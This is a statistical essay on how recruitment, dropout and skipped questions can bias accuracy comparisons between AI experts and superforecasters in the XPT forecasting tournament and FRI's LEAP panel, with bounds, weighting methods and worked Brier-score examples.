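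r × s ≤ full group's average ≤ r × s + (1 − r)

The lower limit assumes that everyone who dropped out would have scored 0, the best possible score, and the upper limit assumes that they would all have scored 1, the worst.

Suppose a study has the XPT's dropout rates and scores only the people who finish, and both groups of finishers average 0.20. Such a tie is realistic, since the Forecasting Research Institute found nearly identical accuracy for the XPT's superforecasters and experts. Because only 49% of the experts finish, the average for all the experts who started could be from 0.098 to 0.608. For the superforecasters, 81% of whom finish, it could be from 0.162 to 0.352. The experts as a whole could therefore have been much better than the superforecasters or much worse.

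Even a clear lead among the finishers would rarely show which group was better as a whole. If the superforecasters who stayed averaged 0.10, the bounds would guarantee that superforecasters as a whole were better only if the experts who stayed averaged more than 0.55, which is far worse than answering 50% to every question.

These bounds are so wide because they allow absurd cases, such as 41 experts who would all have been certain and wrong about everything. Stronger assumptions about the leavers give narrower ranges. In the last column of this table, a positive number means the superforecasters were more accurate:

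| Assumed score of the leavers | Experts' full average | Superforecasters' full average | Experts minus superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.098 to 0.608 | 0.162 to 0.352 | −0.254 to +0.446 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.25 | 0.098 to 0.226 | 0.162 to 0.210 | −0.112 to +0.064 |
| Within 0.05 of the stayers | 0.175 to 0.226 | 0.191 to 0.210 | −0.035 to +0.035 |
| 0.05 worse than the stayers in both groups | 0.226 | 0.210 | +0.016 |

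The assumption that leavers would average no worse than 0.25 requires only that they do at least as well as someone who always says 50%. It is easier to defend over dozens of varied questions than in a study with only a few AI questions, where it could fail if the answers were surprising, as with the Mathematical Olympiad question.

Assuming that leavers and stayers differ by at most 0.05 narrows the range much further, but the data on stayers can't show whether that assumption is right. Scores from earlier questions would help. If the people who later left had scored about the same as everyone else before leaving, a large difference afterwards would be surprising.

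In the last row, leaving has the same relationship to skill in both groups, but the superforecasters score better because the experts lost more people, so including the weaker forecasters who left worsens the experts' average more. In general, if leavers in both groups would score d worse than stayers, scoring only the finishers favors the experts over the superforecasters by (0.51 − 0.19) × d, or 0.32d. The two groups' biases would cancel only if the gap between leavers and stayers were about 2.7 times as large among superforecasters as among experts.

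### Trimming the group that kept more people

Another method removes finishers from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share of their members. In the XPT, about 49% of the experts and 72 of the 89 superforecasters finished, so an analyst would drop about 29 of those 72, leaving about 43 of the original 89.

Nobody knows which 29 superforecasters would have left if they had dropped out as often as experts. The analyst therefore does the calculation twice, first without the 29 most accurate superforecasters and then without the 29 least accurate. Suppose their Brier scores are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30. Without the best 29, the rest average about 0.24, and without the worst 29, about 0.16. If the experts who finished average 0.20, the gap between the groups could be up to 0.04 in either direction. This range is far narrower than −0.254 to +0.446, but it applies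 only to the more persistent members of each group.

Trimming has a firm basis in randomised trials, where economists call the resulting limits Lee bounds. Suppose researchers offer a completion bonus to a random half of a group of forecasters, and more of that half finish. The two halves were alike at the start, so if the bonus never makes anyone leave, the extra finishers stayed because of it. Removing that number of finishers from the top or the bottom of the bonus group's scores gives limits on the bonus's effect on those who would have stayed either way.

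People aren't randomly assigned to be AI experts or superforecasters, so the two groups already differed in age, work and interest in forecasting before anyone dropped out. Their dropout rates differed partly for those reasons. Keeping 49% of each group doesn't make the remaining people comparable, because an expert who stayed despite a demanding job may have little in common with a superforecaster who stayed because they enjoy tournaments.

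Trimming is therefore only a sensitivity check here. If superforecasters still led without their 29 best scorers, their lead among finishers would not depend on having kept more of their strong forecasters. We still would not know how the 41 experts who left would have scored.

### Skipped questions

Dropout rates don't include questions that people skipped while they were still taking part, and Karger says most XPT participants did not answer every question. A participant could have completed all four stages but skipped many questions, or left in August after answering most of them in June. The number of finishers is therefore a poor guide to how many forecasts are missing on a particular question.

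Missing forecasts should not bias the results if people answer exactly the questions that FRI randomly assigned to them, because those who answer a question should then resemble those who don't, apart from chance. Bias can arise when people skip assigned questions or choose extra ones.

Standardising the scores on each question corrects for a preference for easy questions, but it doesn't help when people answer only the questions they know something about. Suppose half of the AI experts follow a benchmark closely and would score 0.10 on a question about it, while the other half would score 0.30. The experts would average 0.20 if they all answered, but 0.10 if only the well-informed half did. If superforecasters felt obliged to answer every question, the study would then compare well-informed experts with superforecasters who may or may not know the subject.

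This comparison is fair for some purposes. A policymaker who can ask several experts, and who trusts them to admit when they don't know, benefits when those who don't know decline to forecast. But an average of 0.10 would be a misleading measure of how well AI experts in general forecast that benchmark.

Filling in the missing answers requires assumptions too. If researchers enter 50% for each expert who skipped the benchmark question, those experts score 0.25 and the group's average becomes 0.175. If researchers enter the median of the answers they have, the average stays at about 0.10. Neither method gives the true figure of 0.20, because the experts who skipped the question would have done worse than both methods assume.

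When very few people answer a question, no method of filling the gaps is very reliable. Only two of the 32 AI experts answered the XPT's question about computing power. If a yes-or-no question got that few answers, the worst-case bounds for the AI experts' average would cover 94% of the scale. Those bounds would be too pessimistic if FRI had never assigned the question to most of the experts. Karger now thinks the XPT should have asked fewer questions or let people concentrate on one topic, mainly because he expects this would have improved engagement and discussion. Either change would probably also have left fewer gaps in the data.

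## How does the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel recruit, pay and keep its forecasters?

When FRI first reported on LEAP, in November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who worked in the AI industry, 68 economists, and 119 people who worked on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. FRI plans to survey them all roughly once a month for at least three years. The organisers began recruiting for LEAP with lists of names, whereas the XPT had screened people who answered a public call.

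### Whom did FRI invite?

For computer science, Murphy and colleagues started with the 200 researchers whose AI papers published since 2012 were cited most. They added 100 highly cited researchers earlier in their careers, and lead authors whose papers reviewers had rated highly at two top machine-learning conferences. The citation search covered dozens of topics, including handwriting recognition and mineral prospecting, so some people on the list may know little about language models.

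Most of the economists were highly cited authors on technology and growth. FRI also invited 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, prominent economists from every part of the discipline. The industry list consisted of people who had worked on leading AI models and randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. FRI chose policy researchers at random, up to five from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

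Invitees could also recommend other people, which led to 172 more invitations. FRI asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Referrals usually bring in like-minded people. This request should have reduced that tendency, although experts might still have favoured opponents they were friendly with over the harshest sceptics they knew.

FRI recruited its superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of them. Most had earned the label in the original tournament, and the rest on the company's public forecasting site. The members of the public came mainly from a group who had worked hard on earlier FRI projects, so they are probably more persistent than most Americans.

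### How many accepted?

Too few experts joined from the first lists, so FRI expanded them. Murphy and colleagues report the size of each list and the number of participants but no overall acceptance rate. Dividing one by the other gives a rough substitute:

| | First list | Expanded list | Took part | Share of expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
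| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The participants in this table add up to 280 instead of 339, perhaps because it leaves out people who joined through referrals. Counting all 339 would raise the overall share to only about 8%. The table groups people by how FRI found them. If FRI found a researcher through her papers but she now works at an AI company, she appears here under computer science, while FRI's results count her as an industry expert.

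FRI invited 67 superforecasters to LEAP, and 60 (90%) took part, compared with a small minority of the 4,000 experts. Who chose to take part could therefore have changed the experts' average a great deal, but can hardly have changed the superforecasters' average. The 67 invited may still differ from other superforecasters.

FRI invited more people from think tanks where few had accepted. This kept some institutions from having almost no one on the panel, but it replaced people who had declined with colleagues who were more willing to take part. If the first five researchers invited from a think tank had declined because they thought forecasting AI was pointless, inviting another 20 would not have added their view to the panel.

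### What does "expert" mean in LEAP?

Only 45% of LEAP's experts are computer scientists or work in the AI industry. FRI wanted people whom policymakers would consult about AI, so the median LEAP expert does not represent AI researchers. FRI gives each of the four categories equal weight to stop the large policy group from dominating. This raises the combined weight of computer science and industry to half.

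The categories are broad. Of the 76 industry experts, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 work for other major AI companies or have contributed to leading models, and the other 35 came from other parts of the recruitment process. The policy group includes staff from the AI Now Institute, which is best known for criticising the power of technology companies, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI.

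Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the categories' forecasts. They compared every pair of categories on 68 forecasts for which it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than the rest, nor were people in industry noticeably more optimistic.

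These groups are small, however, so a modest divide between economists and industry researchers could easily have gone undetected, though the results are good evidence against a large one. With 76 people in each group, a test would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time.

### Do the participants resemble the people FRI invited?

The clearest difference concerns effective altruism. FRI found ties to the movement among 14% of the people it invited and 28% of those who responded. These figures imply that invitees with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees:

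(28/14) / (72/86) ≈ 2.4

FRI defined these ties broadly, to include funding for a person or their employer, public support for the movement, and any work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks. Many of the people counted are therefore probably concerned about these risks, and the ratio is some of the best available evidence that such people join forecasting studies more readily than sceptics. The ratio is well above the 1.5 that Christiano thought plausible for ESPAI, but below the 3 he thought too high.

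The true ratio could be lower than 2.4 because the 14% describes only FRI's first lists. Some respondents were added later, and those later additions may have had more ties to the movement. FRI may also have identified ties more easily among people who had joined and answered questions about themselves.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, the foundation recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Sceptical invitees who looked this up might have been put off because they suspected the panel of having an agenda, but there is no evidence on how many were.

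Staff at top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as other invitees. Respondents were slightly younger than invitees, averaging 37 years old compared with 40. Prominence made less difference, as respondents from the list of most-cited computer scientists averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for everyone on that list.

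FRI corrects for these differences by raking, a method pollsters use to adjust people's weights until the sample matches a target on several traits at once. The traits include age, experience, education, effective altruism ties and work at a top lab. If effective altruism ties were the only trait, each expert with ties would count as half a person (14/28) and each expert without them as about 1.2 people (86/72).

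This weighting made little difference to the results. In each of the first three waves (FRI's term for survey rounds), the median change in the experts' aggregate forecasts was zero. The largest shift on any forecast was 0.38 standard deviations. Over-representing people with ties to effective altruism therefore seems to have had little effect on LEAP's forecasts of AI progress and adoption.

That finding may not extend to AI risk, because the first three waves asked about progress, science and adoption. FRI asked about global catastrophe in the ninth wave, but its post on the results, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), doesn't report how much weighting changed the answers. The weights also don't account for what invitees thought about AI risk before FRI contacted them. If worried researchers without ties to effective altruism were also more eager to join, weighting wouldn't correct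 that bias.

### What do the groups earn, and how long do they work?

FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys and superforecasters $1,000. Members of the public get $8 per survey. The time each group spends follows a different order:

| | Pay per survey | Median time | Implied pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
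| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

Experts earn about four times as much per hour as superforecasters, who spend twice as long on each survey. The recorded times are probably too low, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the survey page, even to look something up. If superforecasters do more outside research than experts, the real difference in effort is larger than the table shows.

The written explanations show a similar difference. Superforecasters exceeded 100 words in 47% of theirs, compared with 25% for experts.

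The higher fee is a sensible way to recruit busy people. A researcher who could earn $150 an hour elsewhere would have earned less than that on the XPT at its lowest payment, but she earns more from a 44-minute LEAP survey. The fee gives her little reason to spend longer on the survey, since she gets the same $166.67 whether she takes 20 minutes or two hours. FRI also awards prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations, which give all groups some reason to work harder. Murphy and colleagues don't state the size of the prizes in their paper's main text.

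FRI gives every forecaster background information and past data for each question. This makes the work easier for experts who have little time, but it can also spread an error through the whole panel. On a question about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, FRI gave forecasters a starting figure of 2%. The researchers who produced that figure later revised their estimates to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who spent 90 minutes on the survey had more opportunity to question the 2% figure than someone who spent 44 minutes.

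### Who keeps answering?

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number of people in each group who answered the second survey, in August and September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report how much participation fell between the second and third surveys, which allows an estimate for the third:

| | Completed at least one of the first three | Second survey | Third survey (estimated) |
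|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | 277 (82%) | 265 (78%) |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 (97%) | 56 (93%) |
| Public | about 1,400 | 1,022 (73%) | 980 (70%) |

Murphy and colleagues say that the number of experts fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, which doesn't fit the other figures. A 23% fall to 277 experts in the second survey would require about 360 in the first, but only 339 completed any of the three surveys. If the count of 277 is right, the fall was at most 18%.

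Superforecasters have again been more likely than experts to keep taking part, but the difference is smaller than in the XPT. Three surveys are too small a part of a three-year project to call this a success yet. FRI's post on the ninth wave, which closed in June 2026, doesn't include the number of respondents.

Keeping the same people matters because one of LEAP's main purposes is to track changes of opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking a consistent panel repeatedly may help to distinguish real changes from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first repeated a question in the eighth wave, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

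Dropout could change the correct answers to some questions. In the first wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. Experts' forecasts for rapid progress averaged 23%. If 23 of every 100 panellists would choose rapid progress, but half of the other 77 left before the vote, the share choosing it would be 37%, even though AI had developed in the same way.

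This question also caused confusion because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) initially presented the answers as probabilities that each scenario would happen. Readers objected in the discussion of FRI's post *Introducing LEAP*, and FRI revised both the post and its report.

### How does LEAP compare with the XPT?

Murphy and colleagues call LEAP in many ways a follow-up to the XPT, and they deliberately changed several parts of the design:

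| | XPT | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June to October 2022 | From June 2025, for at least three years |
| Finding experts | Public call and professional contacts | Lists of about 4,000 people, plus referrals |
| Choosing experts | Analysts judged applicants' backgrounds | Citations, conference papers, employers and public lists |
| Experts on AI | 32 | 339, including economists and policy researchers |
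| Superforecasters | 89 | 60 |
| Experts' ties to effective altruism | 42% had attended a meetup | 28% had ties under a broad definition |
| Basic pay | $2,000 to $10,000 advertised to experts | $2,000 a year for experts, $1,000 for superforecasters |
| Workload | At least 36 to 48 hours over 12 to 16 weeks | Median of about 9 hours a year for experts and 18 for superforecasters |
| Questions | 59 main questions, many of them optional | Five or six per survey, nearly all required |
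| Discussion | Teams, then debate between groups | None |
| Retention | 49% of experts and 81% of superforecasters finished | About 78% and 93% answered the third survey |
| Correction for nonresponse | No list of invitees to weight against | Experts weighted to match the first lists |

FRI now requires people to answer all or almost all the questions in a survey, which may be the most useful change for comparing accuracy. An expert who knows nothing about self-driving cars has to forecast them anyway, so the experts' average depends less on who chose to answer. FRI has also removed teams, so superforecasters can't benefit from unusually good teammates.

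However, the comparison is less specific in LEAP than it was in the XPT, where a result for AI experts covered people whom FRI had classed as specialists in AI. LEAP puts a question about a mathematics benchmark to labour economists as well as to people who build the models.

### How accurate have the groups been?

Experts and superforecasters have made fairly similar forecasts. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on 69% of the 68 forecasts with a clear direction. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. The median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from recently approved US drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for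 experts.

In the ninth wave, superforecasters also gave a higher probability than experts or the public to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

Some of LEAP's questions were due to have answers by the end of 2025, but neither Murphy and colleagues' paper, released that November, nor FRI's post on the ninth wave gives accuracy scores by group. In the XPT, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. If LEAP's experts are underestimating it too, weighting is unlikely to correct the error, because weighting barely changed their forecasts.

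When superforecasters and experts disagreed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress, so fast progress would tend to worsen their scores more. They may still have done better than the experts on particular questions.

Among people who had ever taken part, 82% of the experts and 97% of the superforecasters answered the second survey. Among everyone FRI had tried to recruit, the figures were about 7% and 87%.

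## How large an accuracy gap could participation differences produce on their own?

Two equally skilled groups can get different scores because of who joins, how much they work or who leaves. The worked examples of these effects use invented numbers and the Brier score, on which lower is better. For comparison, the XPT's experts scored about 0.24 better than its superforecasters on four AI questions.

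### When people with one belief are more likely to join

Suppose half of all AI experts give a milestone a 40% chance and the other half give it 10%. If everyone took part, their average forecast would be 25%. If the first half are three times as likely as the second to take part, they make up three quarters of the participants, and the average rises to 32.5%.

| | Average forecast | Its score if the milestone happens | Its score if it doesn't |
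|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| Experts who join | 32.5% | 0.456 | 0.106 |

Selection makes the experts look 0.107 better if the milestone happens and 0.043 worse if it doesn't, although nobody's judgement has changed. Averaging the individual experts' scores, instead of scoring their average forecast, gives similar differences of 0.113 and 0.038.

These gains and losses largely cancel over many questions. If a quarter of such milestones happen, the experts who join score only 0.006 worse on average than experts as a whole. They score better only if more than 28.75% happen, which is halfway between the two average forecasts.

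Chance effects cancel out less across questions when milestones arrive together. With ten unrelated questions, chance would typically move the average effect by about 0.02 in either direction. If one underlying trend decides all ten, chance would typically move it by about 0.065, the same as for a single question.

Selecting people who expect fast progress doesn't always improve accuracy, even on AI questions. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that an earlier set of AI forecasts on Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures based on research publications. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was fairly close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. An optimistic expert could therefore look more skilled in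 a study of benchmarks than in one that counted publications.

### When only one group updates

Suppose two groups both start at 30%, and researchers score their forecasts on two dates. By the second date, one group has seen some news and moved to 70%, while the other hasn't looked at the news and is still at 30%. The milestone then happens. The first group scores 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29, while the second scores 0.49 both times. The gap is 0.20, even if both groups would have drawn the same conclusion from the news.

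This example uses a case in which the update improved the score. If 70% was the right probability given the news, there was a 30% chance that the milestone would not happen, in which case updating would worsen the score by 0.20. The expected improvement is therefore 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.08.

The gap also depends on which forecasts the researchers score. If the milestone happens, the gap is 0.40 when they score only final forecasts, but 0.04 when they score every day of a 68-day question and the first group updates a week before the end.

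In the XPT, only news published before forecasting closed in October 2022 could produce such a gap. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timeline forecasts with FRI, quotes a team that had noticed that Metaculus's median date for a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved six years closer that year. A participant who missed this change would have had less reason to revise a forecast.

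Carelessness has a smaller effect than missed news, unless the errors are very large. A forecast 10 percentage points away from the right probability adds 0.01 to the Brier score on average, and one 20 points away adds 0.04. A careless forecast would have to be about 45 points off to add 0.20.

The XPT's superforecasters probably worked harder than its experts, so differences in effort are unlikely to explain the experts' lead on AI. Equal effort might even have made that lead larger.

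### When weaker forecasters leave

Suppose half the members of a group would have an average score of 0.15 and the other half 0.25, for an overall average of 0.200. If a third of the better forecasters and two thirds of the weaker ones leave, the remaining members average 0.183. The group has lost half its members, about the same share as the XPT's expert group did, but its average score has improved by only 0.017.

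The effect on a comparison would usually be smaller, because the other group loses people too. Suppose the superforecasters start with the same mix of scores and lose a fifth of their members, with weaker forecasters again twice as likely to leave. Their average improves to 0.196. The experts then appear to lead by about 0.013 only because more of them left.

Dropout matters more when the members' scores differ more. In the first example, the improvement is one sixth of the difference between the two halves, so halves that averaged 0.10 and 0.50 would produce an improvement of 0.067. That pattern of dropout could not produce the XPT's AI gap of 0.24, because the halves would have to differ by 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the entire weaker half left, the halves would have to differ by 0.47 to produce that gap.

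These calculations assume that researchers score only the people who stay and that dropout follows a particular pattern. The worst-case bounds are much wider and don't assume any particular pattern of dropout.

### What happened on the XPT's resolved questions

The finding of near parity on the XPT's 38 resolved questions comes from *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Forecasting Research Institute released in September 2025. This table takes the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the four AI outcomes and scores each as a yes-or-no forecast of an event that happened:

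| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.618 | 0.823 |
| MMLU result | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.563 | 0.861 |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.319 | 0.638 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.835 | 0.955 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.584 | 0.819 |

The averages of 24.6% and 9.7% are simple means of the four probabilities. The gap of 0.24 is the difference between the last two averages and only approximates how FRI would have scored the forecasts. For the olympiad question, FRI's chart shows the year in which people expected a gold medal, so the 2.3% and 8.6% presumably come from the range of years they gave. Small probabilities worked out this way can be rough.

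The experts' large lead on AI is compatible with near parity overall because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. If every question counted equally and FRI had used these scores, superforecasters would have needed to lead by only 0.028 on each of the other 34 to draw level. Their forecasts were closer than the experts' on green hydrogen and carbon capture.

FRI doesn't specify in its summary of the analysis which stages of the tournament it scored. First-round forecasts would cover nearly everyone who started and exclude anything people learned from one another. Final forecasts would include the effects of discussion, and perhaps of dropout, depending on whether FRI kept the last forecasts of people who had left.

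FRI also doesn't say in the summary how it handled missing forecasts. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ordinary Brier scores stop being comparable when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose everyone would score 0.60 on each of the four AI questions and 0.05 on each of the other 34. Someone who answers all 38 averages 0.108, while someone who skips two of the AI questions averages 0.081. The second person seems better by 0.027 only because they skipped two hard questions, and this gap is larger than the one in the dropout example. FRI reported its overall comparison in standard deviations, so it may have corrected for this.

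### How few people and questions the AI result depends on

The tournament had 32 AI experts, but far fewer answered some of the AI questions. Hadshar reports that five of them forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, compared with 27 to 32 superforecasters. Nine AI experts and 32 to 34 superforecasters forecast the date of an advanced AI system. If similar numbers of experts answered the four resolved questions, their 24.6% came from very few people.

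The questions about AI spending also drew few answers from AI specialists, so *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* pools all the experts when it compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from Epoch. The pooled estimate matched Epoch's figure of $60 million for current spending on the largest AI training run, while superforecasters put it at $35 million.

A question about economic growth shows how misleading a handful of experts can be. FRI asked whether world output in some year by 2100 would exceed the previous record by more than 15%, a jump that might follow if AI transformed the economy. It put the same question to participants in a survey after the tournament, and many more of them answered. Hadshar gives both sets of medians, counting only people who also took the later survey:

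| | Answered in the tournament | Median | Answered afterwards | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 5 | 25% | 23 | 5% |
| Experts of all kinds | 10 | 16.9% | 58 | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 34 | 2.75% | 78 | 3% |

The gap between AI experts and superforecasters shrank from about 22 percentage points to 2. The superforecasters' median barely changed, although the number answering more than doubled.

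Chance could explain much of the change. If six of the 23 AI experts would have said 25% or more, five picked at random from the 23 would have a median that high about 9% of the time. Or perhaps experts who took explosive growth seriously were more likely to answer the question during the tournament. Some may also have changed their minds by the later survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023 and offered no reward for accuracy. ChatGPT came out during that period, but its release seems more likely to have raised forecasts of AI-driven growth than lowered them.

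Whatever the reason, the answers of the five AI experts who responded during the tournament would have poorly predicted those of the 23 who responded later. This may not be true of the benchmark questions, which concerned the next few years instead of the rest of the century. But the mismatch is a good reason to check how many AI experts contributed to each of the four probabilities before treating them as the view of even the XPT's AI experts.

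The four outcomes are not independent either. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, so anyone who underestimated those models in general was likely to be wrong about all three. The olympiad also depends partly on the same progress. A common approximation for the number of independent questions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between their results. With four questions and a correlation of 0.5, there are effectively 1.6. At 0.8, there are about 1.2. The true correlation is unknown, but four wins by the experts are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four.

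### Could selection explain the experts' lead on AI?

Suppose AI experts as a whole held roughly the same views as the XPT's superforecasters, and the experts' accuracy lead came entirely from which experts joined. For example, 20% of all experts might give the AI outcomes a 40% chance while the other 80% give them 2%. The average across all experts would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 9.6%, almost the same as the superforecasters' 9.7%.

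For the participants to average 24.6% instead, about 59% of them would have to be experts of the optimistic kind. In the field there is one such expert for every four others, while among the participants there would be almost 1.5 for every other expert. Optimists would therefore have to be about six times as likely to join. Smaller ratios explain only part of the gap:

| How many times as likely optimists are to join | Participants' average | Share of the gap explained |
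|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | none |
| 1.5 | 12.4% | 18% |
| 2.4 | 16.3% | 44% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 58% |
| 6 | 24.8% | all |

The ratio of 1.5 is about the size of the largest demographic differences in ESPAI's response rates. The ratio of 2.4 is LEAP's estimate for people with ties to effective altruism, who may differ from people who expect fast progress. Recruiting too many worried experts might have done little to raise the XPT's benchmark forecasts, because the strong proponents of AI risk whom Karger and colleagues studied had especially extreme views only about the long run.

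The answer also depends on how opinion is divided. Each of these invented fields has an average close to 9.7%:

| Optimists | Everyone else | Ratio needed to reach 24.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of experts, who say 80% | 2% | 3.7 |
| 20% of experts, who say 40% | 2% | 5.9 |
| 30% of experts, who say 30% | 1% | 10.2 |
| 40% of experts, who say 22% | 1.5% | impossible |

In the last case, even a study that recruited nobody but optimists would average only 22%.

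For a given average forecast, the ratio needed is lowest when every expert is certain. Here, that means 9.7% are sure the outcome will happen and the rest are sure it won't, which gives a ratio of 3.0. Calculated separately for each question, the minimum ratio is 2.7 for MATH, 3.1 for QuALITY, 4.0 for the olympiad and 4.3 for MMLU. If the decision to join were the only source of the lead, the ratio would have to be at least 4.3 to explain all four results. It would probably have to be higher, because real experts are rarely certain.

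However, these minimums apply only if FRI's group probabilities are means of individual forecasts, and its summary doesn't make clear whether they are means or medians. Much less selection can move a median a long way. Suppose 40% of all AI experts gave the MATH outcome a probability of at least 21.4%. If they were 1.5 times as likely to join as the rest, which is quite plausible, they would make up half of the participants and raise the median to about 21.4%.

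The required ratio also falls if AI experts in general forecast AI better than superforecasters. If the two opinions remain 40% and 2%, but there are enough optimists for the field to average 15%, optimists would need to be only 2.8 times as likely to join as the other experts. If the field averaged 20%, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough. Knowledge and selection could therefore each account for part of the lead.

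Selection among the superforecasters could also contribute. If both groups came from populations that averaged about 16%, the gap would appear if optimistic experts were 2.4 times as likely to join as sceptical ones, and sceptical superforecasters were 2.4 times as likely to join as optimistic ones. There is little sign that sceptical superforecasters were more likely to enter the XPT, since the few known to have declined because of their views were sceptics. But the tournaments that first identified superforecasters may have favoured people who expect slow change, since many dramatic events that forecasters are asked about never happen.

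With so few experts, modest selection could also have combined with luck. In the earlier example, 20% of experts in the field say 40% and the rest say 2%. If the experts who say 40% are 2.4 times as likely to join, the chance that participants would average at least 24.6% on a question is about 28% with five participants and about 7% with nine. Without selection, the chances are 6% with five and 0.3% with nine. This luck would have had to occur only once if the same few people answered all four questions, but repeatedly if different experts answered each one.

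### Knowledge of AI or a shared outlook?

In the survey after the tournament, experts in other fields were no closer to the superforecasters than the AI experts were. They should have been closer if the AI experts gave higher probabilities because they understood the technology. Hadshar reports a median probability of AGI by 2070 of 20% among AI experts, 25% among experts of all kinds and 13% among superforecasters. The median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 for both expert groups and 2060 for superforecasters.

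This suggests that the experts had something in common besides technical knowledge of AI. It might have been the recruitment channels that linked many of them to effective altruism, or familiarity with the debate about AI risk, which the generalists had too. These are long-run forecasts, so the pattern might not hold for benchmarks. Each person's forecasts for the four resolved questions would make this easy to check. If the climate and nuclear experts also gave those outcomes about 25%, technical knowledge would be a poor explanation for the lead. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* linked to raw data from the tournament, so this check may already be possible.

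An experiment with forecasters whom FRI did not recruit also provides evidence of a real difference in knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Forecasters from the prediction company Hypermind, whom the review calls superforecasters, underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but the Hypermind group still guessed too low. The XPT's recruitment can't have caused that gap, although Steinhardt's participants may have been selected in other ways. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated, so people didn't need to be AI specialists to do well.

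These calculations cannot show whether selection happened in the XPT, because they start from invented opinions for experts who never joined. They also cannot cleanly separate belief from knowledge, since an expert who follows language models closely may both expect higher scores and be keener to join.

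## Which study designs and corrections can separate skill from participation?

After a forecasting study ends, researchers can only guess what the missing participants would have predicted. They have to guess less if they plan for missing participants before inviting anyone.

### Define both groups before recruiting

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he would have liked to begin the XPT with 2,000 people "selected in a very specific way". At LEAP's acceptance rate of about 7%, such a list would yield about 140 experts for monthly surveys, and probably fewer for a tournament that takes at least 36 hours. Compiling the list takes staff time, and it shows who didn't take part but not what they think.

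Superforecasters need a list too, and researchers should publish how many people from each list took part. A study of nuclear risk by FRI and the Open Nuclear Network (ONN) shows how hard the second part can be. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, report these numbers:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Received a direct email | 514 | not stated |
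| Registered their interest | 239 | 55 |
| Qualified for the surveys | 171 | 55 |
| Completed the first survey | 110 | 41 |
| Completed both surveys | 109 | 39 |

Professional organisations also advertised the study, so more than 514 experts probably heard about it. The 110 who completed the first survey were therefore at most about 21% of those reached. There is no way to calculate a maximum for superforecasters.

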